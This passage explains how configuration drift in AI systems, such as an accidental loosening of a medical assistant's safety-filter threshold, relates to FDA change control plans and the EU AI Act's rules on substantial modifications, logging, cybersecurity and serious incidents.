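Rushed patching can make drift control harder. If a company installed 200 patches in a week and staff forgot to update the baseline for one in ten, the next check would show 20 differences, all of them security repairs. Software that enforced the old baseline would remove those repairs and reopen the flaws. The release system should therefore update the baseline in the same operation as the patch, and staff should complete any missing tests afterwards.

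### The FDA's plans for future changes

Regulators have mostly written rules for planned changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices seek approval for a plan of future changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to sell the device. If the agency approves it, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

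FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), an earlier edition, divides the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The guidance isn't legally binding, so manufacturers can use another approach that complies with the law. It applies only to software that counts as a medical device, such as software intended to diagnose or treat disease.

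If the medical assistant counted as a device, its company could ask the FDA to accept a plan for adjusting the threshold between 0.60 and 0.70, with a set of harmful and harmless test messages to run before each adjustment. The plan would resemble the baseline's permitted range, except that a regulator would also have reviewed it. It wouldn't authorise an accidental move to 0.85. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers when a change still requires a new application. The manufacturer would still need to check the live device for unplanned changes, because the plan doesn't detect them.

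### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include some medical products and some systems used in employment and education. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed those requirements. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now apply as follows:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
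| Stand-alone high-risk systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for use by public authorities | Full compliance by 2 August 2030 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the dates apply to the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, so they cover the Act's requirements for logging and cybersecurity.

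The Act's main rule on changes concerns "substantial modifications", which under Article 43 require a new conformity assessment (the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements) if the system has already been through one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definition. It covers changes made after a system's launch that the provider's initial assessment didn't foresee or plan, and that either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

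The definition of a substantial modification does not require the change to be deliberate. If the medical assistant were a high-risk system, an accidental rise in its threshold to 0.85 would be an unforeseen change, and it could count as a substantial modification if the weaker filter put the system out of compliance. It is uncertain whether regulators would treat a 45-minute fault this way. A provider would have a stronger defence if its records showed when the fault began, what it affected and when staff restored the approved value.

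The definition matters even more for older systems. Orrick notes that a stand-alone high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A provider that loses track of its settings could therefore miss the change that brings its system under the rules. The definition is also awkward to apply to these systems, because it refers to an initial assessment they may never have had.

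The logging requirement covers both planned and unplanned changes. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including those that help identify a risk or a substantial modification. For the medical assistant, logging the threshold applied to each request would serve this purpose better than logging only approved changes, which would miss the accidental change on the website.

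Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This covers an outside attacker who loosens a filter, but an employee who misuses legitimate access may not count as a third party. Under the amending law, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a high-risk system also satisfies Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets certain conditions in that Act.

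The Act also covers unplanned changes through their effects. Its definition of post-market monitoring includes what a provider does to learn from a system's use and find out whether the system needs immediate correction. A "serious incident" includes a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health. If the medical assistant's weakened filter contributed to a user's death, it wouldn't matter whether anyone had requested the change. If staff restored the filter before anyone came to harm, the fault probably wouldn't be a serious incident, but the company would still have good reason to investigate it.

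Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited providers from launching systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless adequate safeguards reliably prevent this. The safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report. The ban's wording focuses on a system's launch, so it is unclear whether the ban would apply to an image generator that had a working filter at launch and later lost it through drift.
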